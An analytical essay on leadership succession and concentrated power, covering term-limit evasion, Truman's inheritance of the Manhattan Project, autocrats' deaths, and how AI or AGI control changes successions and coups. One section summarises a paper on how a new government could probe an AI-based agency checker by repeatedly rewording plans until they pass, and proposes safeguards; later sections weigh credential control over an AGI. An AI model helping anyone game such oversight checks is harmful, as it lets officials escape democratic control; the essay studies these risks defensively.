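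The American limit is stricter, since it bars anyone from being elected president more than twice in a lifetime. Changing it would require three-quarters of the states to agree. Mulholland, who writes on loopholes in the US Constitution, notes that Trump has suggested he is open to a third term and that the Trump Organization has sold "Trump 2028" merchandise. The word "elected" leaves some room for argument. The Yale law professor Akhil Amar once proposed that a president and vice president could trade offices and, by combining elections to each post, stay in power for up to sixteen years. That scheme depends on an ally who gives the presidency back, and placeholder arrangements failed in four of the six cases that Versteeg and colleagues found.

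### When a new government inherits AI-run administration

Leaders who stay on by legal means have to find out what the rules will let them do. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, argues that AI could make this much easier, partly because of well-meant oversight. Suppose an agency uses a language model to help decide whom to audit. Because the model's outputs are uncertain, the agency adds a checking system that passes or flags each proposed action, with fixed thresholds, standard reasons and full records. Peterson calls the boundary between passed and flagged actions the "alignment surface". After an election, a government that wants to turn the agency on its opponents inherits this system. It can submit a plan, see what the system flags, reword the plan and try again. If people ran the agency, the government would have to win over many officials, any of whom might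 refuse or leak the plan.

In Peterson's model, each attempt has a small chance of both passing the check and lasting long enough to do real damage. If that chance is one in a thousand and the government can make 20 attempts at each of 50 decision points, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. If safeguards cut the attempts to two at each point, the probability falls to about 10%. These figures assume that the decision points are independent. If all 50 shared one checking system and every attempt worked either everywhere or nowhere, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeded would be only 2%, but a success would work at all 50 points.

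Peterson also finds that standardizing the checks can first reduce the danger and later increase it. Clear records make blatant abuse easier to catch, but each further round of standardization catches less, while the checking system keeps getting easier to learn. Leaving out weaknesses unrelated to AI, the chance that an authoritarian successor escapes democratic control is

F = 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−ηxs)

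where F₀ is the chance that open abuse succeeds, x is the share of decisions that go through the AI system, s is the degree of standardization from 0 to 1, and η measures how easily insiders can exploit it. To try this out with invented numbers, let F₀ be 0.5e^(−2s) and ηx be 0.5. The danger is 50% with no standardization, drops to 36% when s is a little under a half, and climbs back to 43% at full standardization. With a fifth as many decisions going through the system, it falls all the way to 16% and never turns up. Whether the reversal happens therefore depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Peterson accepts in an appendix that it may disappear if clearer rules leave fewer gray areas to exploit.

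The paper contains no data, but the record on term limits partly supports its argument. Leaders worked through legal forms, and the public stopped them mostly when they tried something as visible as a constitutional amendment. Many small decisions that all pass review would give protesters much less to rally against. But 40 of those attempts succeeded without such help from AI, so AI may add little where a leader already controls the legislature and the courts. The events of January 2025 suggest that it may also add little where a president can cancel a rule on the first day, since there is then no need to find a way around it. Peterson's mechanism should matter most where the checks rest on statutes that the new government cannot repeal and on courts it does not control.

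Peterson predicts that, after a change of government, publicly contested but procedurally successful actions will be more common in agencies that use AI widely and in standardized ways, especially where insiders get quick feedback. Researchers could test this after the January 2029 inauguration, but they would need to be careful because agencies do not adopt AI at random and a new president may interfere more with the agencies that matter most. Peterson also expects governments to undo only part of what they built under pressure to save money, because a larger system costs more to take apart.

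The paper's safeguards are limiting how many versions of a plan officials can submit, making harmful decisions faster to reverse, and separating the people who check a plan from those who carry it out. Records for outside overseers can stay as detailed as before, provided that insiders cannot use the feedback to practice getting plans approved. In the United States, the separation would need to be required by statute, since otherwise a new president could put the same loyalist in charge of both offices.

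## Secret weapons programs under new leaders, from Truman in 1945 onward

A new president can revoke a public executive order on the first day, but redirecting a secret program takes longer because someone has to explain it to the president first. When Franklin Roosevelt died on April 12, 1945, Harry Truman gained command of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, knowing almost nothing about it. Historians have unusually good records of the next four months, though they disagree about what Truman understood.

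### What Truman knew beforehand

As a senator, Truman led a committee that reviewed defense programs. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, the committee found millions of dollars going to something labeled only "Expediting Production". His staff also asked about a plant near Pasco, Washington. On June 17, 1943, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told Truman by telephone that the plant was part of an important secret development, and that only two or three people in the world knew all about it. Truman let the matter drop, according to the transcript posted as *Truman* (2005).

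The plant was Hanford, which would make plutonium for the bomb. Truman soon learned more than Stimson had told him. In July 1943 he wrote to a judge in Washington State that the site was for a secret weapon that would make a terrific explosion. He therefore exaggerated slightly in his 1955 memoirs, excerpted in *Truman, Harry S*, when he wrote that everything he knew about the project came after he became president.

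Truman learned little more in his 82 days as vice president. Yet Roosevelt had let officials tell seven members of Congress the project's general purpose, according to *Atomic Fission Bombs*, a memo by General Leslie Groves (1945), who ran the project. Groves also listed Henry Wallace, Truman's predecessor as vice president, among the people who had recommended expanding the project in 1942. Wallace had known because Roosevelt chose to include him, and Truman did not inherit that access with the job.

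### The meeting of April 25

On the evening Roosevelt died, Stimson stayed behind after Truman's first cabinet meeting and told him about a new explosive of almost unbelievable power, according to *Day 34 Book Excerpt American Arsenal* (2015). James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told Truman more the next day. Almost two weeks later, on April 24, Stimson wrote to ask for a meeting on "a highly secret matter" and explained that he had not pressed for one earlier because of the pressure on the new president (*Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman*, 1945). The delay was considerate, but it also meant that the official responsible for the bomb decided when the president would hear about it.

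Truman met Stimson and Groves the next day. Stimson brought a three-page memo, and Groves, who came in by a back door to avoid reporters, brought one of 23 pages. The historian Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, puts the meeting at no more than 45 minutes, which left less than two minutes a page even without discussion. Groves recalled that Truman kept interrupting and complained that he did not like to read papers.

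In his memo, Stimson focused on the bomb's consequences, warning that it might destroy modern civilization and that the United States could not expect to remain its only owner. Groves explained how the factories separated uranium, where the ore came from and which governments had signed secret agreements. His short section on operations gave Japan as the target, without naming a city, and about August 1 as the date for the first bomb. Groves also said that earlier reports to Roosevelt had come back to him after delivery, so that only one office held the papers.

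According to the memo, about 79,000 people already worked at the uranium plants in Tennessee, 6,500 operated Hanford and 6,100 worked at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The first meeting to choose target cities took place on April 27, two days after the briefing, and required no action from Truman.

The historian Kuznick gives Truman more credit for understanding what he heard. Truman later recalled that Stimson feared the bomb could destroy the whole world, and that he himself "felt the same fear" while listening and reading. He could have felt that fear and still understood the plans poorly, since the three pages he read were enough to convey the danger but 45 minutes was too little time to question a program of that size.

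### Did Truman decide to use the bomb?

Truman claimed in his memoirs that the final decision on where and when to use the bomb was his. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr 2005), a collection of declassified documents, describes how historians disagree about how much he decided. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think Truman made a real decision, choosing between different forms of diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein finds that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb. Robert Norris describes Truman's decision as one not to override existing plans. Groves took much the same view in his own memoirs, calling it "noninterference".

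The written record favors Bernstein and Norris. On June 1, a committee set up by Stimson recommended using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning, and Truman agreed that day. But according to Not Even Past, a history website, the closest he came to ordering its first use in writing was approving a press release. The National Security Archive (2017), which published Burr's collection, concludes that Truman later claimed more responsibility than the documents support.

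Truman also had little guidance if he wanted to follow Roosevelt's wishes. Wellerstein points out on his blog, Restricted Data, that very few documents reveal what Roosevelt planned to do with the bomb. Stimson and Groves were therefore best placed to tell Truman what Roosevelt had intended. In *Why We Used the Atomic Bomb*, Stimson later recalled never hearing Roosevelt or any other responsible official suggest that the weapon should not be used in war.

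Wellerstein goes further and argues that Truman misunderstood what he was allowing. In May 1945 Kyoto topped the target list. It had more than a million inhabitants, many war factories and a large educated population that the planners hoped to impress. Stimson wanted to spare it, and on July 24, at the Potsdam conference, Truman agreed. The next day Truman wrote in his journal that he had told Stimson to aim at soldiers and sailors, "not women and children", and that the target would be "a purely military one".

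No city on the list fitted that description. The target committee had asked for urban areas at least three miles across, and civilians made up most of the population in all of them. *A "purely military" target?* (Wellerstein, 2018) suggests that Stimson stressed the contrast between Kyoto, a civilian city, and Hiroshima, which had an army base, and that Truman thought Hiroshima was a military installation. Publishers Weekly's review of Wellerstein's book *The Most Awful Responsibility* adds that a sample announcement given to Truman named "Nagasaki Naval Base" as the target.

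Truman may also not have expected a second bomb so soon. A telegram that Stimson showed him on July 24 gave dates of about August 6 for the first bomb "of tested type", which used plutonium, and about August 24 for the next. It left out a uranium bomb of a different, untested design that would be ready at almost the same time as the first plutonium bomb. The strike order of July 25, which Groves drafted, told the air force to drop additional bombs as soon as the project staff had them ready. Stimson and the army chief of staff, George Marshall, approved the order. In *Official Bombing Order, July 25, 1945* (1945), the editor writes that Truman also approved it. But in *Alex Wellerstein on the craft of nuclear history*, an interview with Thomas (2026), Wellerstein said he had seen no evidence from the time that Truman even saw it.

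Bernstein and Richard Frank allow that Truman may have been deceiving himself about the target when he wrote the journal entry. That is hard to rule out, since people can deceive themselves in private writing too. Still, the journal is fairly good evidence of what Truman believed, or wanted to believe, on July 25. The case that Nagasaki surprised him is weaker because it depends on what the surviving papers don't contain. On the morning of August 8, Stimson briefed Truman on the scale of the destruction at Hiroshima. The second bomb fell about eleven hours later, and no record shows Truman trying to stop it. He may not have known it was coming, or he may have known and accepted it.

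### The order of August 10

On August 10 Groves reported to Marshall that another bomb would be ready to use in about a week. Marshall wrote on the memo: "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." That afternoon Truman told the cabinet he had ordered a halt, according to Wallace, who was now secretary of commerce. Truman said the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible and he did not like killing "all those kids".

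The new rule of August 10 left the president's legal powers unchanged but changed what would happen if he did nothing. The July order had the air force dropping atomic bombs as fast as the project could deliver them, and now it could not drop another without Truman's approval. Bernstein and Sherwin argue that tight control from Washington, instead of delegation to Groves, could have prevented the bombing of Nagasaki. Robert Maddox replies that a second attack was needed because Japanese hardliners could have explained away the first.

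The project's staff kept working after the order. Groves pushed to have the next bomb ready as early as possible, and on August 13 one of his associates discussed with an army planner how atomic bombs could support an invasion. Japan surrendered the next day, so the rule was never tested for long against generals who wanted to continue.

### Who should hold the weapons

After the war Truman tried to make the rule last. In *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill for Domestic Development* (Truman, 1946), he told the bill's sponsor that he considered the control of atomic energy a subject of "paramount importance and urgency". The bill became the Atomic Energy Act, which he signed on August 1, 1946. The act put nuclear production under a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission (National Park Service, *Manhattan Project Leaders*). In January 1947 the commission took over the bombs as well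 as the factories.

The armed forces wanted custody of the bombs back. As long as civilians held the plutonium, an air force commander could not use a bomb without their cooperation, whatever his orders. If the military held the bombs, the president would have to rely on officers to obey him. Truman refused a request for custody in July 1948. He told officials that the bomb was not a military weapon because it wiped out women and children, which suggests that the bombings of August 1945 still troubled him.

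Truman partly gave way on military custody of atomic bombs during the Korean War. In April 1951 he transferred nine bombs to the military, days before he dismissed General Douglas MacArthur for challenging his authority. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* reports Wellerstein's view that the two decisions were part of an unspoken bargain, in which the military got some custody and Truman made clear that generals answered to civilians.

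Dwight Eisenhower, the next president, put most of the growing stockpile in military hands. He also gave certain commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack left them unable to reach the president. The decision still officially belonged to the president, as Truman had claimed, but civilian custody of the weapons no longer backed up that claim.

### Later American handovers

Truman tried to spare others his own experience. In 1949 Congress made the vice president a member of the National Security Council, and in 1952 Truman offered both presidential candidates intelligence briefings. But being informed did not always give a successor a choice. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb on November 1, 1952, three days before the election. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American science during the war, had wanted to delay the test so that the next president could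 decide whether to hold it. Ten days after the test, an official of the Atomic Energy Commission visited Eisenhower at a golf club in Georgia to tell him that the bomb had worked and had destroyed the island where it was tested.

John F. Kennedy learned of a CIA plan to invade Cuba on November 18, 1960, ten days after winning the election. Eisenhower had approved the program in March, and the agency was training Cuban exiles in Guatemala. CIA director Allen Dulles warned that canceling would create a "disposal problem", since the exiles would return to the United States and talk. Kennedy kept the plan but moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs and cut the air strikes meant to protect it. Some 1,400 exiles landed on April 17, 1961, and within three days Cuba's army had defeated them and taken most of them prisoner. No one can know whether the original plan would have worked, but Kennedy ended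 up with a version that neither he nor its designers would have chosen from the start.

Kennedy also inherited a nuclear war plan that Eisenhower had approved in December 1960. At full strength, it called for launching more than 3,000 nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union, China and their allies, and it left the president very few options. Kennedy received a formal briefing on it in September 1961, almost eight months after taking office, and a more flexible plan replaced it in 1962. For more than a year, he would have had to fight a nuclear war largely with Eisenhower's plan, even though he wanted other choices. In 1962 he also ordered electronic locks for nuclear weapons in Europe, so that soldiers could not set them off without a code.

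Barack Obama inherited a secret cyber operation from George W. Bush in 2009. Code-named Olympic Games, it used malicious software to damage the centrifuges with which Iran enriched uranium. The United States has not officially acknowledged the operation, and the best-known account is David Sanger's. He reported in the *New York Times* in 2012 that Bush met Obama privately days before the inauguration and urged him to keep it. Obama did, and sped it up. In 2010 the software escaped onto the internet, where researchers named it Stuxnet. According to Sanger, Obama asked whether to shut the program down, then let it continue. Unlike Truman, Obama had been told about the program he would inherit before he took office, though by its strongest supporter.

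### Britain, Pakistan and South Africa

Clement Attlee was Winston Churchill's deputy for much of the war, but Churchill did not tell him about the atomic bomb. Under a secret agreement made at Quebec in 1943, Britain and the United States each needed the other's consent to use the bomb against a third country. Britain consented on July 4, 1945. Attlee became prime minister on July 26, eleven days before the United States bombed Hiroshima.

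Congress did not know about the Quebec agreement either when it passed the Atomic Energy Act, which cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets. Roosevelt had also promised Churchill during the war that their countries would continue working together after Japan's defeat, but his copy of that agreement had gone missing in Washington. Someone had apparently filed it among naval papers because its title used the code name "Tube Alloys". A secret commitment may fail to bind a successor because nobody left in office knows about it.

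In January 1947 Attlee and a small group of ministers secretly approved a British bomb, without a debate in Parliament or the full cabinet. When Churchill returned to office in October 1951, he discovered that Attlee's government had spent nearly £100 million on the project without Parliament noticing. Churchill had supported an atomic bomb since the war and had no reason to stop one that was almost finished, so he let the project continue, and Britain tested its first bomb a year later. Like the Soviet program after Stalin, Britain's survived a change of leader with little disruption.

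In Pakistan, Benazir Bhutto became prime minister in December 1988, after more than a decade of military rule. President Ghulam Ishaq Khan and the army chief, Mirza Aslam Beg, kept control of the nuclear program. Bhutto later said that they shut her out and that she learned more about the bomb from a CIA briefing in Washington in 1989 than from her own officials. Beg said that she was informed. Even on his account, Bhutto had little power over the program, because she could not replace the people who ran it. The president also had the power to dismiss her, and he did so in August 1990.

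F. W. de Klerk became president of South Africa in 1989 and ended its nuclear weapons program within months. The country had six finished bombs and a seventh under construction. Workers took them apart by 1991, and de Klerk told the public about the program in 1993. He had known about it for years from an earlier post as minister for energy. The program employed only a few hundred people. The threats that had justified it were fading as the Cold War ended and Cuban troops left Angola. Critics suspect that de Klerk also wanted to keep the bombs from a government led by the African National Congress, which came to power in 1994. His decision left later governments without the bombs, though South Africa kept the enriched uranium.

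### How authority and working control come apart

A new leader can gain legal authority by swearing an oath, but learning about a secret program takes much longer. In 1945, Stimson, Groves and their staff had that knowledge. They had chosen what to build and when, and they also chose how to describe the options to Truman. Stimson compared Kyoto with Hiroshima, which gave Truman a moral choice between two cities but not the option of sparing every city.

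Secrecy made it hard for others to correct Truman's understanding of the bomb. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and dozens of other project scientists signed a petition asking Truman to publish detailed surrender terms for Japan and consider the arms race that using the bomb could start. Burr notes that Truman, who was on his way to Potsdam, never saw it. Outsiders could not easily have made the same case to him because they were not supposed to know the bomb existed.

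Schedules also make programs harder to stop. By the time a new leader understands a program, its staff may be days from a test or an invasion, and stopping has visible consequences while continuing requires no action. Ross summarizes Wellerstein's description of the bomb project in April 1945 as "essentially self-sustaining". Truman still changed the rule within about a day of Nagasaki, once he knew what the bombs did, and de Klerk, who already knew his program well when he took office, shut it down. These are famous cases rather than a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often new leaders get their way.

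### Where an AGI project would differ

A secret government AGI project would probably repeat much of this. Its managers would decide what to show a new president, and could describe a system's abilities accurately while saying little about the tasks it was already doing. But the president would know more than Truman did, because private companies build today's frontier models and sell access to them. Any incoming leader would know roughly what such systems can do and could ask people outside the project for advice. The secrets would more likely concern an unreleased model or a hidden use of a familiar one.

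The August 10 rule would be hard to apply to AGI. In the summer of 1945 the project expected to supply perhaps three bombs in September and seven or more in December, so a president could consider each one. An AGI could take millions of actions a day, too many for a president to approve individually. Express authority could apply only to a few large steps, such as starting a training run or changing whose instructions the system follows.

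Physical custody also helps less with AGI. The third bomb's plutonium was still in the United States on August 10 and had to cross the Pacific before anyone could use it, whereas model weights can be sent across an ocean in minutes or hours. Encryption is a rough equivalent of Kennedy's locks. It can stop someone with a stolen file from running it, but not an engineer who also has the key. Because weights are easy to copy, a president who wanted to end an AGI program as de Klerk ended his nuclear program could not prove to the next government that no copies remained. Inspectors in South Africa could at least compare the uranium with the production records.

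The largest difference is the workforce. Truman could not have quickly redirected the Manhattan Project, because tens of thousands of people would have had to learn new jobs and some might have objected. If an AGI did most of the work, a new leader with the right credentials could redirect it with a single instruction. The leader could also ask the system for a briefing immediately, whereas Truman waited two weeks for Stimson to suggest one. However, whoever trained the system could have slanted its answers. Managers would find it harder to keep control for themselves, but a reckless leader would also face much less delay and resistance.

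## What happens when an autocrat dies

Nobody disputed Truman's right to succeed Roosevelt because the law had settled it in advance, but autocracies often have no succession rule that people trust. When Islam Karimov died in September 2016 after ruling Uzbekistan for 25 years, the constitution gave power to the chairman of the Senate. But the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, took over, and the country stayed calm, according to Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016).

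### Why autocrats avoid naming an heir

An autocrat needs generals, ministers and party officials, and rewards their loyalty with money, posts and protection. As the ruler ages, these people start to wonder who will reward them next. If nobody knows, each has reason to prepare for a fight, or to start one before a rival does. Naming an heir removes the uncertainty, but it gives one person a motive to get rid of the ruler and the supporters to do it. The political scientist John Herz described this danger, now known as the crown-prince problem, in 1952.

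*After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) describes how Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan handed the presidency to his chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, in 2019 but kept real power as chairman of the Security Council. During mass protests in January 2022, Tokayev forced Nazarbayev out of that post and arrested his allies. In Zimbabwe, Robert Mugabe seemed to be preparing his wife, Grace, to succeed him, but the army removed him before he could install her.

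The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that a young heir is safer for a ruler than an old one. If everyone lives to 75 and the ruler is 55, a son of 30 can wait 20 years and then rule for 25, or seize power now and rule for 45. If a failed coup would leave him with nothing, it is worth trying only if its chance of success is above 25/45, or about 56%. A brother of 50 would rule for five years if he waited and 25 if he seized power now, so he needs only a chance above 20%.

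In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) tested Tullock's argument on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Some states practiced primogeniture, in which the eldest son inherits the throne. Others practiced agnatic seniority, in which the ruler's eldest brother inherits it. In the rest, the elite elected a king, usually from the royal family.

| Succession rule | Monarchs | Deposed by domestic rivals | Average reign | Average age gap to successor |
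|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

Kings who were already strong may have found it easier to impose primogeniture, which would make the rule look better than it is. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore compared periods within the same state, which removes lasting differences between states. The risk of deposition was still 66% lower under primogeniture than under election, though a dynasty could have grown stronger shortly before it changed the rule. They also counted a succession law only once a successor had come to power under it and lasted a year, so laws that failed immediately are missing.

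Monarchs with a brother next in line did worse than elected monarchs in most comparisons, which suggests that an heir of similar age was more dangerous to the ruler than no heir. But primogeniture could put a child or an incompetent ruler on the throne. In the eleventh and twelfth centuries, foreign enemies deposed more monarchs in states with primogeniture than in other states, and this pattern reversed only later.

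### When the ruler dies of natural causes

The deaths of European monarchs often set off civil and international wars, as OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) recounts. Modern dictators' deaths are usually followed by much less upheaval. *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) examines all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. The regime was intact the following year in 87% of these cases, compared with 43% after other exits. After five years, the figures were 76% and 32%. Coups took place in the same year as 6% of the deaths and 32% of other exits.

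Much of this difference comes from selection. The leaders who died in office had ruled for 16 years on average, while those who left in other ways had ruled for seven. Suppose there are 100 dictators, half of them with loyal inner circles. Rivals overthrow 40 of the 50 with disloyal circles and ten of the 50 with loyal ones. The other 50 die in office, and 40 of them leave a loyal circle behind. The regimes of these 50 would tend to survive even if the deaths themselves calmed no one. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz make a similar inference in the university press release *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), where they say that people who stayed loyal to the end mostly like the existing arrangement and agree on a successor to keep their privileges.

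The comparison group also exaggerates the contrast. It includes revolutions and foreign invasions, which often remove the leader and the regime at once. Among regimes that survived the first year, about 87% of those whose leader had died naturally were still in power after five years, compared with about 74% of the others. Most of the gap therefore arises in the first year.

Autocratic regimes in general end at a rate of almost 5% a year, so a 13% chance of collapse by the year after a ruler's death is well over twice the usual risk. Most regimes still survive a ruler's death in office. Of the roughly ten that collapsed, about seven gave way to another dictatorship and three to democracy, though these numbers are too small to support precise percentages.

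The risk of collapse was higher where power rested on one person. Good Authority puts the collapse rate at 22% for highly personalized dictatorships and 6% for the rest. Recent protests or coups also raised the risk. In Guinea, institutions evidently depended on the leader more than they appeared to. Ahmed Sékou Touré had a ruling party, a legislature and regular elections, but when he died in 1984, the army seized power before the party could install a successor, then disbanded the party and abolished the constitution.

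Even in personalist regimes, the group around the ruler usually stays in power after the ruler dies. Its members often have a strong reason to preserve the regime. In Lyutova's interview *A very grim portrait*, Frantz explains that they would be unlikely to have a job under a new one, especially where everything has depended on one person. Long rule also makes death in office more likely. Among personalist leaders who had ruled for at least 20 years and left office between 1992 and 2019, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that 40% died in office, while protests ousted 20%. The most likely successor to such a ruler is therefore someone from the same circle.

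Even when a regime survives an autocrat's death, the new ruler can change its policies a great deal. Frantz points out that repression eased after Stalin's death but probably grew worse in North Korea after Kim Jong Un succeeded his father. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied economic growth in countries whose leaders had died in office from illness or accident. Growth changed more after these deaths than chance would explain, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse, and the effect was strongest in autocracies.

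### When someone kills the ruler

*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) gets around the selection problem for assassinations by comparing successful attempts with near misses. It covers 298 attempts on the lives of national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. Countries where someone tries to kill the leader differ from other countries, but once the attempt is under way, luck largely decides whether the leader dies, so the comparison comes close to a natural experiment. In November 1939, for example, Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking.

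Jones and Olken found that countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after a failed attempt. Assassinating a democratic leader had no such effect. Later changes of leader were also more likely to follow regular procedures after a successful assassination. There was weaker evidence that failed attempts made a move to democracy slightly less likely, perhaps because the surviving ruler cracked down. Part of the 13-point difference may therefore come from the effect of failed attempts.

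These results are consistent with those of Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, who compare natural deaths with other exits from office, while Jones and Olken compare assassinated rulers with those who narrowly survived an attempt. Democracy was uncommon after failed attempts, so even with an extra 13 percentage points after successful ones, it was still the less likely outcome. When Islamist extremists killed Anwar Sadat of Egypt in 1981, his vice president, Hosni Mubarak, quickly replaced him and the regime survived.

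An assassination is probably still more disruptive than a death from illness. Illness often gives the inner circle months to agree on a successor, while most assassinations give it no time. An assassin can strike early in a reign, before rivals have challenged the ruler and lost. The attack may also kill likely successors. If a foreign state carried it out, that state can threaten the next ruler too.

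### Stalin, Beria and the hydrogen bomb

Joseph Stalin had ruled the Soviet Union for more than two decades when he suffered a stroke on March 1, 1953. His guards, afraid to disturb him, did not find him until that night, and doctors came only the next morning. He had named no heir. On the evening of March 5, shortly before he died, the party leaders met and divided his powers. Georgy Malenkov became head of the government. Lavrenty Beria became his first deputy and took over a ministry that combined the ordinary police with state security.

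Beria had also directed the Soviet nuclear program since August 1945, through the Special Committee. The program had tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and was now preparing to test its first hydrogen bomb. Malenkov later accused Beria of ordering that test without telling the rest of the leadership. Malenkov had reason to exaggerate because he was justifying Beria's arrest, but Avraami Zavenyagin, a senior manager in the program, also told the party's Central Committee that Beria had signed the order alone.

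Nikita Khrushchev, who ran the party's central office, feared that Beria would use the security forces against his colleagues. He won over Malenkov and others, and on June 26 they confronted Beria at a meeting in the Kremlin. Army officers led by Marshal Georgy Zhukov had been waiting in a nearby room, and came in with guns and seized him. Because Beria's troops guarded the Kremlin, the officers waited until dark before driving him out. A secret court sentenced him to death that December.

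On the day of Beria's arrest, the leadership abolished the Special Committee and gave its work to a new ministry with a deliberately dull name, the Ministry of Medium Machine Building. Zavenyagin and other senior managers stayed on, as did the scientists, including Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director, and Andrei Sakharov, who had conceived the bomb's design. They tested the bomb on August 12, 47 days after the arrest.

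The program survived losing both the ruler who had ordered it and the man who ran it because thousands of other people knew how to do the work and accepted instructions from the new ministry. For the same reason, Beria could not use it to save himself. He could speed up or delay a bomb but not make the program's staff fight the army for him. His police were a greater threat to the other leaders, who kept them from intervening by acting in secret and taking Beria away from anyone who might obey him.

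The group that won the Soviet succession struggle in 1953 kept removing its own members. According to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, the party leadership forced Malenkov out in February 1955, and insiders removed Khrushchev in 1964. The regime itself lasted until 1991.

### Iran and Venezuela in 2026

On February 28, 2026, American and Israeli airstrikes killed Ali Khamenei, who had been Iran's supreme leader since 1989. The regime named his son Mojtaba as successor about a week later, according to Hafezi and McDowall's *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (2026). Mojtaba Khamenei had never held a government post, though observers believed he was second-in-command in his father's office, according to Space War's profile *Mojtaba Khamenei*. By early June he had issued about a dozen written messages but had not appeared in public, and he had reportedly been wounded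 in a strike.

For months after Ali Khamenei died, it was hard to tell who was in charge of Iran. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) reported on July 1 that a group of military, clerical and civilian figures was making the decisions. Mojtaba Khamenei missed his father's main funeral ceremonies that month and did not send even a written message. Azizi (2026) argues in *Tehran Games*, an opinion piece published on December 5, that Mojtaba is now consolidating power and that the rise of Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards, reflects the growing strength of hardliners close to Mojtaba.

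Iran's regime has survived for nine months since its leader was killed in wartime. This fits the account that insiders rally to protect their positions, but a foreign attack also gives them a reason to stay together that an ordinary death would not. It is also too soon to apply the five-year measure.

In Venezuela, American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 and left most of his government in place. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president for a 180-day term. MercoPress' *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (2026) reported on July 3 that the term was about to run out with no clear plan for what would follow. Lombardi's *Delcy Rodríguez como encargada del régimen acentúa la crisis institucional en Venezuela* (2026) reported that jurists insisted she had to step down and the country had to hold elections.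 But in October, The Rio Times' *Venezuela Politics Explained, Who Holds Power in 2026* (2026) still listed her and the generals among the country's main power holders.

Rodríguez made more than 50 appointments in her first six months, including ministers and deputy ministers (Fermín, *A seis meses de la extracción*, 2026). Whether Maduro's regime survived depends on how "regime" is defined. Rodríguez comes from the same ruling group, but Geddes and colleagues also consider who influences policy, and the United States now has a large say in it. TIME titled its 2026 article about her *How Delcy Rodríguez Went From Maduro Loyalist to Trump Proxy*. A foreign power can gain influence over a state, and over any AI that the state controls, by removing one person and bargaining with the deputy.

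Soldiers also overthrew the president of Madagascar in October 2025 and the president of Guinea-Bissau in November. In both countries, officers took power themselves instead of leaving it to the president's deputies.

### An AGI under one ruler

If an autocrat controlled an AGI, the succession would depend heavily on who held the access credentials. A ruler who kept the only set would be well protected against insiders, since killing the ruler could lock them out of the system. But the ruler's natural death would lock them out too. If the weights were encrypted, they might have to train a new AGI, and meanwhile the old one might keep following the dead ruler's last instructions until someone cut its power.

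Giving an heir a second set of credentials would solve that problem but make the crown-prince problem worse. In the example based on Tullock's argument, the 30-year-old son gained by waiting unless a coup had more than a 56% chance of success. If the credentials let him turn the police and the army's machines against his father with one instruction, his chance might be 80%, and he would gain more from a coup than from waiting, despite his youth.

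One compromise is to split the key among several people. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to do this so that any group of a chosen size can rebuild the key, while a smaller group learns nothing about it. A ruler could give shares to seven officials and require four to cooperate. The inner circle could then carry on after the ruler's death, but any four could also combine against a living ruler, much as Khrushchev and his allies combined against Beria. To prevent this, the ruler could have the system accept their shares only after, say, 30 days without contact from him, but plotters might then cut off his communications for a month. A ruler in hiding, as Mojtaba Khamenei appeared to be, would have to keep proving to the system that he was alive and free.

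An inner circle that held the credentials might still be unable to govern. Most of the regimes in Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's data survived because the dead ruler had needed many people, who stayed loyal and had something to lose. A ruler whose AGI did the work of ministries and security services could manage with far fewer. Such a regime would resemble the highly personalized dictatorships, 22% of which collapsed, and might be even more fragile. But an AGI that kept paying salaries and running the police would give the survivors more time to agree.

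Beria's colleagues needed only to arrest him, because the program's staff then took orders from someone else. If he had controlled an AGI that obeyed his credentials, they would also have had to cancel those credentials at the moment of his arrest, and to plan the arrest without the AGI noticing and warning him.

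## Coups, and how obedient AI changes them

Beria fell because army officers obeyed his rivals and his own troops did not find out in time to stop them. Most coups depend on similar conditions. A few hundred soldiers cannot defeat a whole army, so plotters need the other units to join them or stay in barracks.

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that officers in a coup mainly want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. Their choices depend more on what they expect other officers to do than on what they think of the government. Game theorists call this a coordination game. The officers also have to choose quickly and with poor information. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes that people on the ground struggle to tell whether a coup is working, and that guessing wrong is dangerous.

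Suppose a commander thinks the coup will succeed with probability p. Joining a coup that fails would cost the commander L, and defending a government that falls would cost K. Leaving politics aside, joining is the safer choice when

p > L / (L + K)

If failed rebels face execution while defeated loyalists only lose their jobs, L might be five times K. The commander should then join only if the coup has more than an 83% chance of success. The plotters therefore have to look as if they have already won. Once a few commanders believe this and join, the others have more reason to believe it.

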